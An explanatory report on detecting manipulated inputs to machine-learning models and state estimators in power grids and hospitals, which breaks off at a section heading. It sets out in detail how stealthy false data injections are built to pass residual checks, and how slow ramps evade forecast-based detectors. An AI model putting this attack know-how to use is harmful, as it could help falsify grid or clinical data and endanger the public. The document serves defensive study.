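# Detecting manipulated inputs to machine-learning systems in power grids and hospitals

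## What is a manipulated input, and how could one reach a model in a grid or a hospital?

Grid operators use voltages and power flows measured across the network to choose which generators to run. Clinicians base treatment decisions partly on monitors, scans and laboratory results. Machine-learning models increasingly process these data before anyone acts on them. They forecast electricity demand, predict a diabetic patient's glucose level, or mark a possible tumour on a scan.

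A manipulated input is data that someone has altered to make a model or estimator give a wrong result. A detector is a rule that gives each input a score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The downstream model is the model or estimator that uses the input if the detector does not flag it.

Research on manipulated inputs draws on both power engineering and computer science. Power engineers have long checked incoming measurements because meters fail and links drop, while computer scientists came to the subject through neural networks. In *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues (2020) credit Szegedy and co-workers with first showing that carefully crafted changes to an input make these networks err.

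### From a grid meter to a dispatch decision

A wind farm's turbines, for example, feed a substation, usually unstaffed, where instruments measure voltage, current and power. A remote terminal unit, a small industrial computer, collects the readings, converts them to digital form and sends them to the grid operator. It also carries out commands the operator sends back. The operator's staff monitor and control equipment through software called a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, 2024) describes the same chain for grids in general, along with phasor measurement units, newer instruments that measure voltage, current and frequency at high resolution.

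The farm often connects to the operator through a cellular router. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, Polish distribution operators typically require this traffic to pass through a serial connection with an industrial protocol, which makes it harder for an intruder at the farm to reach the operator's network. The serial connection would not stop a false voltage reading sent in the correct format.

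In the control centre a program performs state estimation, the calculation of the grid's voltages and angles from redundant, noisy measurements. The usual model is

$$z = h(x) + e$$

where $z$ is the list of measurements, $x$ the unknown voltages and angles, $h$ the equations of the network and $e$ the noise. There are more measurements than unknowns, so the program can search for the $x$ that fits best, and a residual test can then check how far the measurements lie from the values which that $x$ implies. Dispatch software takes the estimated state, adds a forecast of demand and sets the output of each generator.

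Manipulated data can also reach a power grid through its demand forecast. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a forecasting program may get its weather data from an outside service, and that a false temperature reading, off by as little as one degree, can shift the predicted demand considerably. If the forecast is too high, the operator starts unneeded generators, and if it is too low, the operator may have to cut off some customers' power.

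An attacker could alter data at the instrument, in the remote terminal unit, on the communication link, in the SCADA database or at the weather service. A detector would sit after all of these, just before the state estimator or the forecasting model.

### From a sensor or scanner to a clinician

*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent chain for a person with diabetes. A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading about every five minutes and sends it to a phone app, which passes it to a cloud server, where a detector checks it. If the reading passes, a neural network predicts the coming glucose level, the app turns the prediction into a suggested insulin dose, the patient approves the dose and a pump delivers it. If the detector flags the reading, the patient may review it and the sensor may measure again. The patient's review may miss a false reading because,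 as Elnawawy and colleagues note, a physiologically plausible false value can look reasonable to a patient under time pressure.

In one threat model, the attacker sits between the sensor and the app and gets in through a weak wireless protocol or malware on an intermediate component.

In a hospital, the scanner's computer reconstructs an image from raw sensor data and sends it over the network to an archive, where the model and the radiologist's workstation both fetch it. Someone with access could change the image on the scanner's computer, in transit or in the archive. Patient records could similarly be changed in the database that holds them. The detector again fits naturally at the last step before the model.

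A detector placed at the model's input can catch only manipulation that happens before the data reaches it. If an attacker changes what appears on an operator's screen, or changes the model's output on its way to a clinician, the model's input may be sound and the detector has nothing to flag.

### Kinds of alteration, and innocent look-alikes

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a particular kind of model err. Agah and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

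$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is the true input, $y$ the correct output, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible but is still small enough to pass the ordinary checks for bad data. The change doesn't have to correspond to anything in the patient's body or on the grid.

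Content tampering, by contrast, changes what the data mean. For example, a tumour added to a chest scan can mislead the radiologist as well as the model.

In power systems, the usual term for a manipulated input is false data injection, which means replacing true grid measurements with chosen false values. The injection is called stealthy if the false values agree with the grid's physical equations and so do not change the results of the standard checks. Replayed data do not fit this definition neatly, because every value is genuine. The attacker records an uneventful hour and later presents it as current, so only the time is false.

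The subject here is data altered while a trained model is in use. Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker changes the examples a model learns from, building in an error to exploit later. Agah and colleagues found some overlap in the grid literature between work on poisoning and work on false data injection. They separate the two mainly by method, using "poisoning" for machine-learning attacks that involve computed perturbations. They also found far less research on poisoning than on attacks during use, which they attribute to a common assumption that training is secure. That assumption also matters for detectors, because many of them learn from data. In one paper they review, poisoned data harmed an anomaly detector for smart meters.

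Inputs can also look odd with no attacker involved. Meters drift and electrodes come loose. Qayyum and colleagues describe how a patient who moves during an MRI scan, which can take several minutes, leaves false structures in the image. Distribution shift is a broader, non-malicious change over time or between sites that makes current data differ from the training data. Qayyum and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which models trained on past years predicted deaths and lengths of stay less well in later years. A detector that learned what is normal from those earlier records would presumably start to flag ordinary new patients.

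A fault and an attack can produce exactly the same number. They differ in intent, which a detector cannot measure, so it can show at most that an input is unusual in some specified way.

### What the attacker knows and can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker fully knows the downstream model and can calculate how changing each value would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and must use trial and error or estimate how the model behaves. Elnawawy and colleagues test white-box attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the error grows fastest. They also test a black-box attack that searches a set of permitted changes for one that produces a valid but misleading input.

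Some grid researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" differently. Agah and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the original data set, and a black-box attacker as one who has to estimate it. The "white-box" detection rates in a grid paper and a medical paper may therefore involve quite different attackers.

An attacker's access to a model's inputs is separate from their knowledge of the model. An attacker may know a model in full but be unable to change its inputs, or may control one sensor out of hundreds but know nothing about the software behind it. Control of the weather data could be enough to distort a demand forecast, without any access to the grid itself. Elnawawy and colleagues imagine an attacker with considerable access, who can change one or more vital signs and read the other entries on the phone, including those the patient typed in. This lets the attacker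 choose a false heart rate that still fits the recorded blood pressure.

But this attacker does not know that a detector exists. Elnawawy and colleagues state this assumption, which is common in such experiments and favours the detector. An adaptive attack, designed to both mislead the model and escape the detector, is a harder test, so a detection rate measured without one is probably closer to a best case than to an expected one.

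### Scores, thresholds and counts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 inputs pass through a detector and that an attacker has altered 100 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unaltered | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of manipulated inputs that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of unaltered inputs that the detector flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that were manipulated, here 90 out of 288, or about 31%.

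So more than two alarms in three are false, although the detector is wrong about only one unaltered input in fifty. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, and in a real control room or ward they are presumably much rarer than one input in a hundred. Accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, is almost uninformative here because a detector that never flagged anything would score 99%.

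All the counts in the table are for one threshold. A lower threshold would catch more manipulated inputs but also raise more false alarms, and a higher one would reduce both. Elnawawy and colleagues observe that a missed attack can let a wrong prediction into the clinical workflow, while false alarms can be associated with slower responses to later alerts that matter.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unaltered one (ties count half). An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. But the AUC also gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUC can differ widely at the very low false-alarm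 rates that a busy hospital could tolerate.

### Four things to compare an input with

A score has to come from a comparison with something, and four candidates cover most of the methods.

Physical laws are the natural choice for checking a grid's inputs. Power that flows into a junction must flow out again, and the residual test uses equations of this kind. The body has regularities too, such as the link between heart rate and blood pressure, but they are looser, so an attacker can alter readings more without violating them.

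Checking an input against its own recent history requires no equations. If a glucose reading arrives every five minutes, a sudden jump from the last value is suspicious, and a slow drift is less so. A good replay of old readings may show no break. Replayed values can also satisfy the physical equations if the attacker replays all the meters together. If the attacker leaves one meter out, its live readings may disagree with the replayed ones.

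Many detectors use a population of normal examples, and score an input by its distance from them. One of the simplest such scores is the modified Z-score,

$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(x_i - \tilde{x})}{\mathrm{MAD}}$$

where $x_i$ is the reading, $\tilde{x}$ the median of the data set and MAD the median distance of the readings from that median. The standard rule marks a reading as an outlier when $M_i$ is above 3.5 or below −3.5. Elnawawy and colleagues applied the rule to unaltered data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes, and on average it marked 11.9% of a patient's values. In a large set of intensive-care records the average was only 4.8%, yet for one patient it reached 37.2%. Nobody had attacked these data. Sick people are statistically unusual, and Elnawawy and colleagues stress that such values may be genuine and medically important. More elaborate detectors learn how several signals move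 together over time, which helps, but they still have to tell a rare illness from an attack.

The last option is to examine how the downstream model reacts to the input. A detector can compare the activity inside the neural network with the activity that normal inputs produce. It can also simplify the input slightly, for instance by reducing the number of grey levels in an image, and check whether the model's output changes sharply. Simplification often removes the effect of a finely computed perturbation but usually preserves a true finding. This check would probably do poorly against content tampering, because a convincing false tumour also remains after simplification, and the model reacts to it much as it would to a real one.

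### The public record

The best-known case of falsified readings comes from outside both sectors. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the industrial control systems of Iranian nuclear facilities. Analysts who examined the code found that it recorded normal sensor values and replayed them to the monitoring system while it drove centrifuges outside their safe range. The replayed data deceived operators and conventional control software, and no machine-learning model was involved.

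The attacks on the Ukrainian grid caused blackouts through false commands. In December 2015, intruders entered the systems of several distribution companies and opened circuit breakers by remote control. A year later, malware now known as Industroyer sent breaker commands at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Published accounts do not attribute either outage to false measurements that misled an estimator.

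The closest thing to a hospital case is a warning about a bedside monitor. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025), based on its analysis of three versions of the monitor's firmware. An attacker who exploited the flaws could write arbitrary data to the device and run code on it, according to CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory*, and the monitor might also leak patient information and sensor data to an outside network. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, issued its own notice, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), which covers the same monitor under a second brand name. The warnings establish that a route to false vital signs existed but contain no evidence that anyone used it. The FDA knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths,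 according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*.

The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 went much further, but they left the grid operators' software with missing data rather than false data. At some 30 wind and solar farms, the attackers corrupted firmware and deleted files on remote terminal units. The farms kept generating power but lost contact with their grid operators. The security company Dragos could not tell whether the attackers had also tried to send operating commands, according to The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026).

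CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another target, a smaller heat-and-power plant that supplies 50,000 residents. The attackers stopped its controllers, which also stopped a steam turbine. Maintenance was under way at the time, and the plant's staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake, according to the full account in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. CERT Polska describes no falsified readings there either.

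Attackers altered data in a 2026 campaign against the United States, which seven federal agencies describe in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), first issued in April and updated in July. The attackers used the open internet to reach programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. They changed the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without alerting staff. A notice on the same campaign from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the lead agency for the security of water systems, also lists "software-based mechanical sensor tampering". The targets included government bodies, water utilities and energy organisations, but the agencies do not specify which sector suffered which effect. A falsified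 reading at an electricity company is therefore possible but unconfirmed. A check on a forecasting model's inputs would in any case have missed a change made only to the display.

Two other events of 2026 add little evidence. A small British generator went offline for four days in July, and a minister confirmed a cyber incident, but nobody has released the method, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). In *Hacking the Grid*, Zonouz (2026) attributes the Caracas blackout of 3 January to manipulated control systems, but this is unconfirmed. His own research is more relevant, because he and his colleagues have demonstrated malware that calculates what the sensors would read on a normally running grid and sends those values to the control room while the equipment is in trouble.

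As of October 2026, there is no publicly known, confirmed case of an adversarial perturbation against a working model in either sector. One likely reason is that attackers have not needed one. In Poland they logged in with default passwords, and someone who can stop a turbine directly gains little from slightly changing a forecast. But such attacks could also have gone undetected. The intruders in Poland erased traces of their activity, and CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of the compromised firewalls at the wind and solar farms. Most people who came across a successful perturbation would also mistake it for an ordinary model error.

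## How do grid operators check their measurements, and which false data pass?

The residual test usually catches a single badly wrong reading, but at any threshold it will miss a set of false readings that are together consistent with a possible state of the grid.

### From readings to an estimate

A bus is a point in a grid where lines, generators and loads meet. The alternating voltage at each bus is a wave, and the bus's phase angle measures how far that wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a chosen reference bus. Power flows mainly from the bus that is ahead to the bus that is behind. Engineers often use a simplified description, the DC power-flow model, in which the flow on a line equals the difference between the angles at its ends divided by the line's reactance, which is its opposition to alternating current. (The name is a little misleading, since the grid it describes carries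 alternating current.)

Take three buses joined in a triangle by lines of reactance 1, with a meter on each line. Bus 1 is the reference, so its angle is zero and the unknowns are the other two angles, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. The model for the three readings is

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_{12}\\ z_{13}\\ z_{23}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\theta_2\\ \theta_3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix} e_{12}\\ e_{13}\\ e_{23}\end{pmatrix}$$

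or, for a grid of any size, $z = Hx + e$. The matrix $H$ has a row for each of the $m$ measurements and a column for each of the $n$ unknown angles, and it depends only on which lines are in service, their reactances and where the meters sit.

Noisy readings almost never fit any set of angles exactly. Weighted least squares picks the angles that come closest, by minimising

$$J(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\left(z_i-(Hx)_i\right)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

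where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error (the standard deviation) of meter $i$, so that accurate meters count for more. The minimum has a closed form,

$$\hat{x}=(H^{\mathsf T}WH)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}Wz$$

in which $W$ is a diagonal matrix with the entries $1/\sigma_i^2$ and $\hat{x}$ is the estimated state.

Suppose the meters on lines 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 read 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Angles of $-0.1$ at bus 2 and $-0.2$ at bus 3 reproduce all three readings exactly, because the first and third readings add up to the second. An exact fit requires this, since the drop in angle from bus 1 to bus 3 must be the same by either route.

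### Two tests on the residual

The residual is $r = z - H\hat{x}$. If someone changes only the second reading, from 0.2 to 0.5, no pair of angles can produce the readings 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The least-squares fit gives flows of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so the residual is $-0.1$, $0.1$ and $-0.1$. Its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 0.173.

Whether 0.173 is too large depends on how accurate the meters are. The chi-square test therefore uses the weighted sum $J$ at the estimated state, $J(\hat{x})$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, $J(\hat{x})$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom. The operator sets the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. The triangle has one degree of freedom, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of about 6.6. With meters that typically err by 0.01, the altered reading raises $J(\hat{x})$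 to 300.

The largest-normalised-residual test examines the measurements one at a time. It raises an alarm if

$$\max_i \frac{|r_i|}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}}}>3,\qquad \Omega=R-H(H^{\mathsf T}WH)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}$$

where $R$ is the inverse of $W$ and holds the variances of the meter errors. The diagonal entry $\Omega_{ii}$ is the variance that noise alone would give to residual $i$. Dividing by its square root puts all the residuals on one scale, which matters because the fitting step shrinks some of them more than others. A common procedure discards the measurement with the largest value, estimates the state again and repeats until the rest pass.

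All three normalised residuals in the triangle are 17.3, so the test shows that a reading is wrong but not which one. Locating the error would take more than one spare measurement.

The cut-off of 3 is a convention, and it does not suit every grid. Normal noise pushes about one residual in 370 past it, so in a network with 700 measurements, an average of nearly two residuals would exceed it by chance each time the estimator ran. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) instead describes a threshold calculated from the operator's chosen false-alarm rate.

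Any threshold lets some small false values pass because they look like noise. With the same meters and the 1% chi-square threshold, someone who knew nothing about the grid could shift the second reading by about 0.04 without an alarm. Larger false values have to be chosen more carefully to pass.

### False readings that agree with one another

If the readings are instead 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the first plus the third again equals the second. The angles $-0.1$ and $-0.5$ reproduce all three exactly, so the residual is zero. Bus 3 actually draws 0.3 from its two lines, but the estimate puts its demand at 0.9. Software that plans generation, or works out what would happen if a line failed, would start from three times the actual load.

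Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on any grid that the linear model describes. Let the attacker choose an error $c$ for the estimated state and add $a = Hc$ to the measurements. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a=(H^{\mathsf T}WH)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}W(z+Hc)=\hat{x}+c$$

since the matrices in front of $Hc$ cancel $H$ and leave $c$. The new residual is

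$$r_a=z+Hc-H(\hat{x}+c)=z-H\hat{x}=r$$

The estimate moves by exactly $c$, and every entry of the residual stays the same, including the part due to noise. In the triangle, $c$ shifts the angle at bus 3 by $-0.3$, and $a$ adds 0.3 to the second and third readings.

The proof covers every test that uses only the residual, including both standard tests. Lowering the threshold would therefore flag more of the altered snapshots only by flagging more unaltered ones too. Engineers already knew that several related errors could mask one another, and they had developed more elaborate ways to identify the bad readings. But Liu and colleagues point out that those methods still relied on the size of the residual to decide whether there were any bad readings.

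Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026) simulated both kinds of false data in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*. They trained a classifier on residuals from a standard 14-bus test network under the linear model. At a false-alarm rate of about 6%, it flagged 99% of the false values inserted without regard to the power network, but only 7% of the stealthy ones, which is roughly what chance would give. With features of the network traffic added, it still flagged only 6% of the stealthy values.

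The theorem assumes that the attacker knows $H$, meaning the current layout of the network, the line reactances and the positions of the meters. It also assumes that the attacker can alter every measurement whose entry in $Hc$ is not zero. These measurements can be few, because each angle affects only the meters at its own bus and around its neighbours. In a 300-bus test network with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found an undetectable attack that needed only four. Putting a chosen error into one chosen angle took at most 27 meters if the other estimates were allowed to change too. Both figures assume that the attacker can choose which meters to alter. When the meters were picked at random, the attacker needed about 30–70% of them for a reasonable chance of success.

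The same algebra shows how an operator can rule out these attacks, at least under the linear model. If the meters that an attacker cannot touch are enough to determine every angle, the only undetectable $c$ is zero. In the triangle, two secure meters are enough. The estimator can also use constraints that need no meter. For example, a bus without a generator or a load must have zero net power, so an attack that would require a different value there fails. Teixeira and colleagues found that adding sensors, or securing some existing ones, makes stealthy attacks much harder.

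### The nonlinear model that operators use

Control centres normally estimate the state with the full alternating-current equations, $z = h(x) + e$. The state now includes the size of the voltage at each bus as well as its angle. The measurements include voltages and reactive power, the part of the flow that moves back and forth without delivering net energy. On a line without losses, the ordinary power flow is

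$$P_{ij}=\frac{V_iV_j}{X_{ij}}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the voltages at the two ends and $X_{ij}$ is the reactance. The DC model sets the voltages to 1 and replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself. Because $h$ is curved, the estimator can't solve for the state in one step. It approximates $h$ by a straight line at a first guess, solves that easier problem and repeats from the new guess until the answer settles. The residual tests then work as before, with $h(\hat{x})$ in place of $H\hat{x}$.

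In this model, the false readings 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 no longer fit perfectly. If the voltages are all 1, readings of 0.1 on line 1–2 and 0.4 on line 2–3 imply about 0.49 on line 1–3, so the false 0.5 is off by 0.01. The mismatch for the original readings was only 0.001.

An attacker who knows $h$ and the present state $x$ can remove the mismatch by injecting $a = h(x_a) - h(x)$, where $x_a$ is another physically possible state. The altered measurements are then those the grid would have produced in state $x_a$ with the same noise.

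Hoque and colleagues tested such an attack on the 14-bus network with a full nonlinear estimator, using 72 measurements for 27 unknowns. The attacker shifted one estimated angle by 4 degrees. The chi-square value averaged 43.6 both before and after the attack, below the threshold of about 70 for 45 degrees of freedom at a 1% false-alarm rate. The largest normalised residual stayed at 2.47. The chi-square value had an AUC of 0.51 as a score for separating attacked from unattacked snapshots.

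A four-degree error is serious because, on a line with a reactance of 0.1, it corresponds to a flow of about 0.7 units, or 70 megawatts at the customary 100 megawatts per unit.

The same attack on a 118-bus network with 700 measurements and 235 unknowns moved the estimate by 4.02 degrees. The chi-square value stayed at 417, below the threshold of 539, and the largest normalised residual stayed at 2.95, just under the cut-off of 3.

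These results confirm the algebra on a working estimator, but they provide little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed in practice, because the simulated attacker had all the information needed to guarantee success. The test networks also had synthetic loads, one noise level for every type of meter and no phasor measurement units. Better meters would leave less room for small inconsistencies, but they wouldn't expose false values that are fully consistent with each other. To detect those, an operator needs something besides the snapshot's residual, such as a test over time or a detector trained to recognize normal states.

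### Why partial knowledge exposes an attacker

Hoque and colleagues found that an attacker with partial knowledge of the grid was easier to detect than one with less or more knowledge. Using the linear 14-bus model, they varied how much of the injection the attacker could make consistent with the network, from a crude change on one line to a perfect $a = Hc$.

In the triangle, suppose an attacker wants the false set 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 but has the direction of the third meter wrong, and so subtracts 0.3 from its reading instead of adding it. The readings become 0.1, 0.5 and $-0.2$, and the residual has a norm of 0.346, twice what it was when the attacker changed the second reading alone. A coordinated attack changes more readings, and each one that moves the wrong way, or should have moved and didn't, is inconsistent with the others. The residual falls back to the level of noise only when nearly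 all of the readings are consistent.

An attack designed on the linear model has a similar problem under the nonlinear test, because the matrix $H$ gives the slope of $h$ at only one operating point. A small step along the slope stays close to the curve, but the gap grows roughly with the square of the step, so a shift large enough to be useful to the attacker also tends to leave a larger residual. The slope also changes with demand and generation, so one calculated in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. Mistakes about the grid's layout add to both effects. In 14-bus simulations by Hoque and colleagues, the nonlinear chi-square test stopped flagging attacks designed on the linear model only when the attacker's knowledge of the layout approached 50–100%.

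These attacks usually fail, but Teixeira and colleagues found an exception. They tried linear attacks on real control-centre software, using an example network of 27 buses and 40 branches. In the cases they studied, the attacks went undetected even when the false values were very large. They also proved, for the equations that link power flows to angles, that under certain conditions the same injection remains consistent after the operating point moves. The main condition is that the move must not affect the lines whose flow readings the attacker has altered.

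This experiment tested one network, and the attacker had an accurate linear model of it. But it is the only one of these experiments that used the kind of software operators run, and its result should make operators wary of relying on nonlinearity for protection. It also suggests that an attacker may not need "full knowledge" of the grid. Accurate information about the area around the target could be enough, even if the attacker's information about distant parts of the grid is out of date.

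Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) extended their analysis in a longer journal version under the same title. They found that an attacker who cannot construct an exactly consistent injection can still put some error into the estimate by exploiting the measurement error that the tests already tolerate.

### How realistic is full knowledge?

Liu and colleagues describe the obstacles to such attacks in the journal version. The layout of a grid changes often, through daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in substations protected against intruders. Even if the false data pass the tests, experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The linear model also becomes inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the effect of attacks that depend on it.

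Some of the information is easier to get. The 2009 paper mentions satellite photographs and a commercial map of North America's power plants, major substations and high-voltage lines. But a map does not show which breakers are currently open, and on the evidence above, an attacker with a nearly correct layout can do worse than one who makes no attempt at coordination.

To carry out an exact attack on the nonlinear estimator, an attacker must know the grid's state as well as its layout. An attacker who knows the operator's estimate of the state can avoid detection, according to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), but that estimate is difficult to obtain in practice.

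Write access is probably the harder requirement. Islam (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, calls it impractical to assume that every bus has a sensor and that the attacker can write to all of them. Operators with limited budgets put sensors on only selected buses, and an outsider rarely gains control of every channel, so the false values have to agree with genuine ones that the attacker can't change. The Polish attacks show that intruders can reach many sites at once, but they don't show whether those sites had the right combination of meters for a stealthy attack.

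Recent work weakens the case for treating secrecy about the network as a defence. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) studies three attacks in which a neural network learns from past measurements to generate plausible false ones. The attacker has neither the line parameters nor a copy of the operator's software. The standard chi-square test caught at most 5% of these attacks on nonlinear models of the 14-bus and 118-bus networks.

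The false readings passed because their residuals were smaller than normal, and the standard test raises an alarm only when residuals are too large. The residuals were small because the neural networks reproduced the regular patterns in the data but smoothed away much of the random meter noise. This attacker still needs a long record of the grid's measurements and a position between the substations and the control centre from which to replace the readings. Both are hard to get, but keeping the grid's layout secret does not make them any harder to get.

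## What can detect false data that the standard grid checks miss?

A stealthy injection shifts the estimated state without changing the residual, so operators can check how the estimate changes over time and how far it lies from the grid's usual operating states. The messages that carry the readings may also contain evidence. Some machine-generated attacks leave a trace in the residual that the standard tests miss. Operators can also make any stealthy injection harder to construct by changing the grid itself.

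### Forecast errors that add up

Demand usually changes gradually, so an operator can forecast the next estimate from the last few and look at the error. One large error may only mean that a factory has switched on its furnaces. A run of errors in the same direction is more suspicious, and the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds them up. Hoque and colleagues apply it to an estimated angle in four steps:

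1. Forecast the next value, $\tilde{x}_t$, by extending the recent level and trend. (They use Holt's method, which updates the level and the trend after each new estimate and gives recent estimates more weight.)
2. Divide the forecast error by its typical size in normal operation, $\iota_t = (\hat{x}_t-\tilde{x}_t)/\hat{\sigma}_t$.
3. Add the result to a running sum. In the test's usual form, $C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+\iota_t-k)$, where the allowance $k$ stops ordinary noise from accumulating. A second sum with the sign of $\iota_t$ reversed covers downward shifts.
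4. Raise an alarm when either sum passes a threshold.

Suppose that $k$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 5. An isolated error of 3 raises the sum to 2.5, and the sum then falls back to zero. Six errors of 1.5 in a row raise it to 6 and trigger the alarm, even though each error is smaller.

On the 14-bus network with the full nonlinear estimator, this test detected a sudden stealthy shift almost as soon as it began, with an AUC of 1.00, compared with 0.51 for the chi-square value. But if the attacker raises the false shift by the same small amount at every step, Holt's method soon includes that rise in its forecast, and the errors shrink back to the level of noise.

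### Distance from normal operating states

A stealthy injection corresponds to a physically possible state of the grid, but that state may be unusual. In the three-bus triangle, the false shift at bus 3 raised that bus's apparent demand by 0.6 and the apparent supply at each of the other two by 0.3. Real demand rarely changes this way. Most loads follow the same daily cycle, so the angles tend to rise and fall together.

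Principal component analysis finds such patterns by looking for the few directions along which a set of data varies most. If two angles always moved together, a plot of one against the other would be close to a line, and a point well away from the line would be suspect even if each angle was ordinary on its own. Hoque and colleagues build their operating-state test on the same idea:

1. Collect estimated states from normal operation, and put every coordinate on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
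2. Find the $K$ directions that account for most of the variation.
3. Scale each new estimate in the same way to get $q$, and calculate the part of it that those directions can't reproduce, $\rho = \lVert (I-P_K)\,q\rVert$, where $P_K$ projects onto the $K$ directions.
4. Run a CUSUM on $\rho$, and raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

If the test keeps too few directions, normal variation ends up in $\rho$. If it keeps every direction, it reproduces the attack as well and $\rho$ is always zero. Hoque and colleagues chose the number of directions, $K$, by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on normal data held back from the fit. This gave 6 directions for the 27 unknowns of the 14-bus network and 8 for the 235 unknowns of the 118-bus network. The common rule of keeping enough directions to explain 99.9% of the variation would have kept 20 and 165, because much of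 the variation in an estimated state is noise. That rule produced a badly calibrated detector on the 118-bus network.

The distance $\rho$ depends on the size of the false shift and hardly at all on how gradually the attacker introduced it. On the 14-bus network, $\rho$ exceeded three standard deviations of its normal variation once the shift reached about 0.36 degrees.

An attacker can get around this test by shifting the values at many buses together in a pattern that resembles normal variation. Hoque and colleagues calculated that when an attacker shifts a single coordinate, on average 88% of the squared, scaled shift falls outside the normal directions, so an attacker with a single target cannot hide most of the change. They did not simulate an attacker who coordinates many buses, and their loads were synthetic. On a real grid, a line outage or an unusual holiday could move the state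 away from the learned pattern without an attack.

### The slow-ramp experiments

Hoque and colleagues ran both tests on stealthy injections that grew by a fixed angle at each step. They ran 50 attacked trials at each growth rate and set every threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, then measured the actual rate on separate normal data. The table gives the share of trials each test detected.

| Growth per step | Forecast test, 14 buses | Operating-state test, 14 buses | Forecast test, 118 buses | Operating-state test, 118 buses |
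|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 4.5% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

At 0.02 degrees per step on the larger network, the operating-state test detected 48% of the attacks and the forecast test detected 14%. The operating-state test also raised fewer false alarms, so its higher detection rate was not due to a looser threshold. These estimates are rough, however. The 1.1% false-alarm rate reflects a single alarm in 90 normal runs, and with only 50 trials, the operating-state test's true detection rate could be as low as about a third.

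A simpler calculation, which assumed ideal noise and an exactly consistent injection, had predicted that the operating-state test would detect nearly every attack at this speed. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the false shift was still too small when the runs ended. In the 14-bus runs it reached about 0.46 degrees, just above the 0.36 degrees at which $\rho$ stands out. They have not measured the equivalent figure for 118 buses. Each run on that network lasted 40 steps, so the shift cannot have exceeded 0.8 degrees, which corresponds to a flow of about 14 megawatts on a line with a reactance of 0.1.

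The table doesn't separate the effect of an attack's speed from the effect of its size, because the slower attacks were also smaller when the runs ended. The operating-state test would probably catch more of the slow attacks if they continued, but an attacker satisfied with a few megawatts could stop early.

Combining the tests did not always help. A detector that used the larger of the two scores, each adjusted for its threshold, matched the operating-state test on the 14-bus ramps. On 118 buses it detected only 40% of the slowest attacks, at a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. Detection probably fell because a combined threshold has to allow for false alarms from both tests.

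### What network traffic reveals

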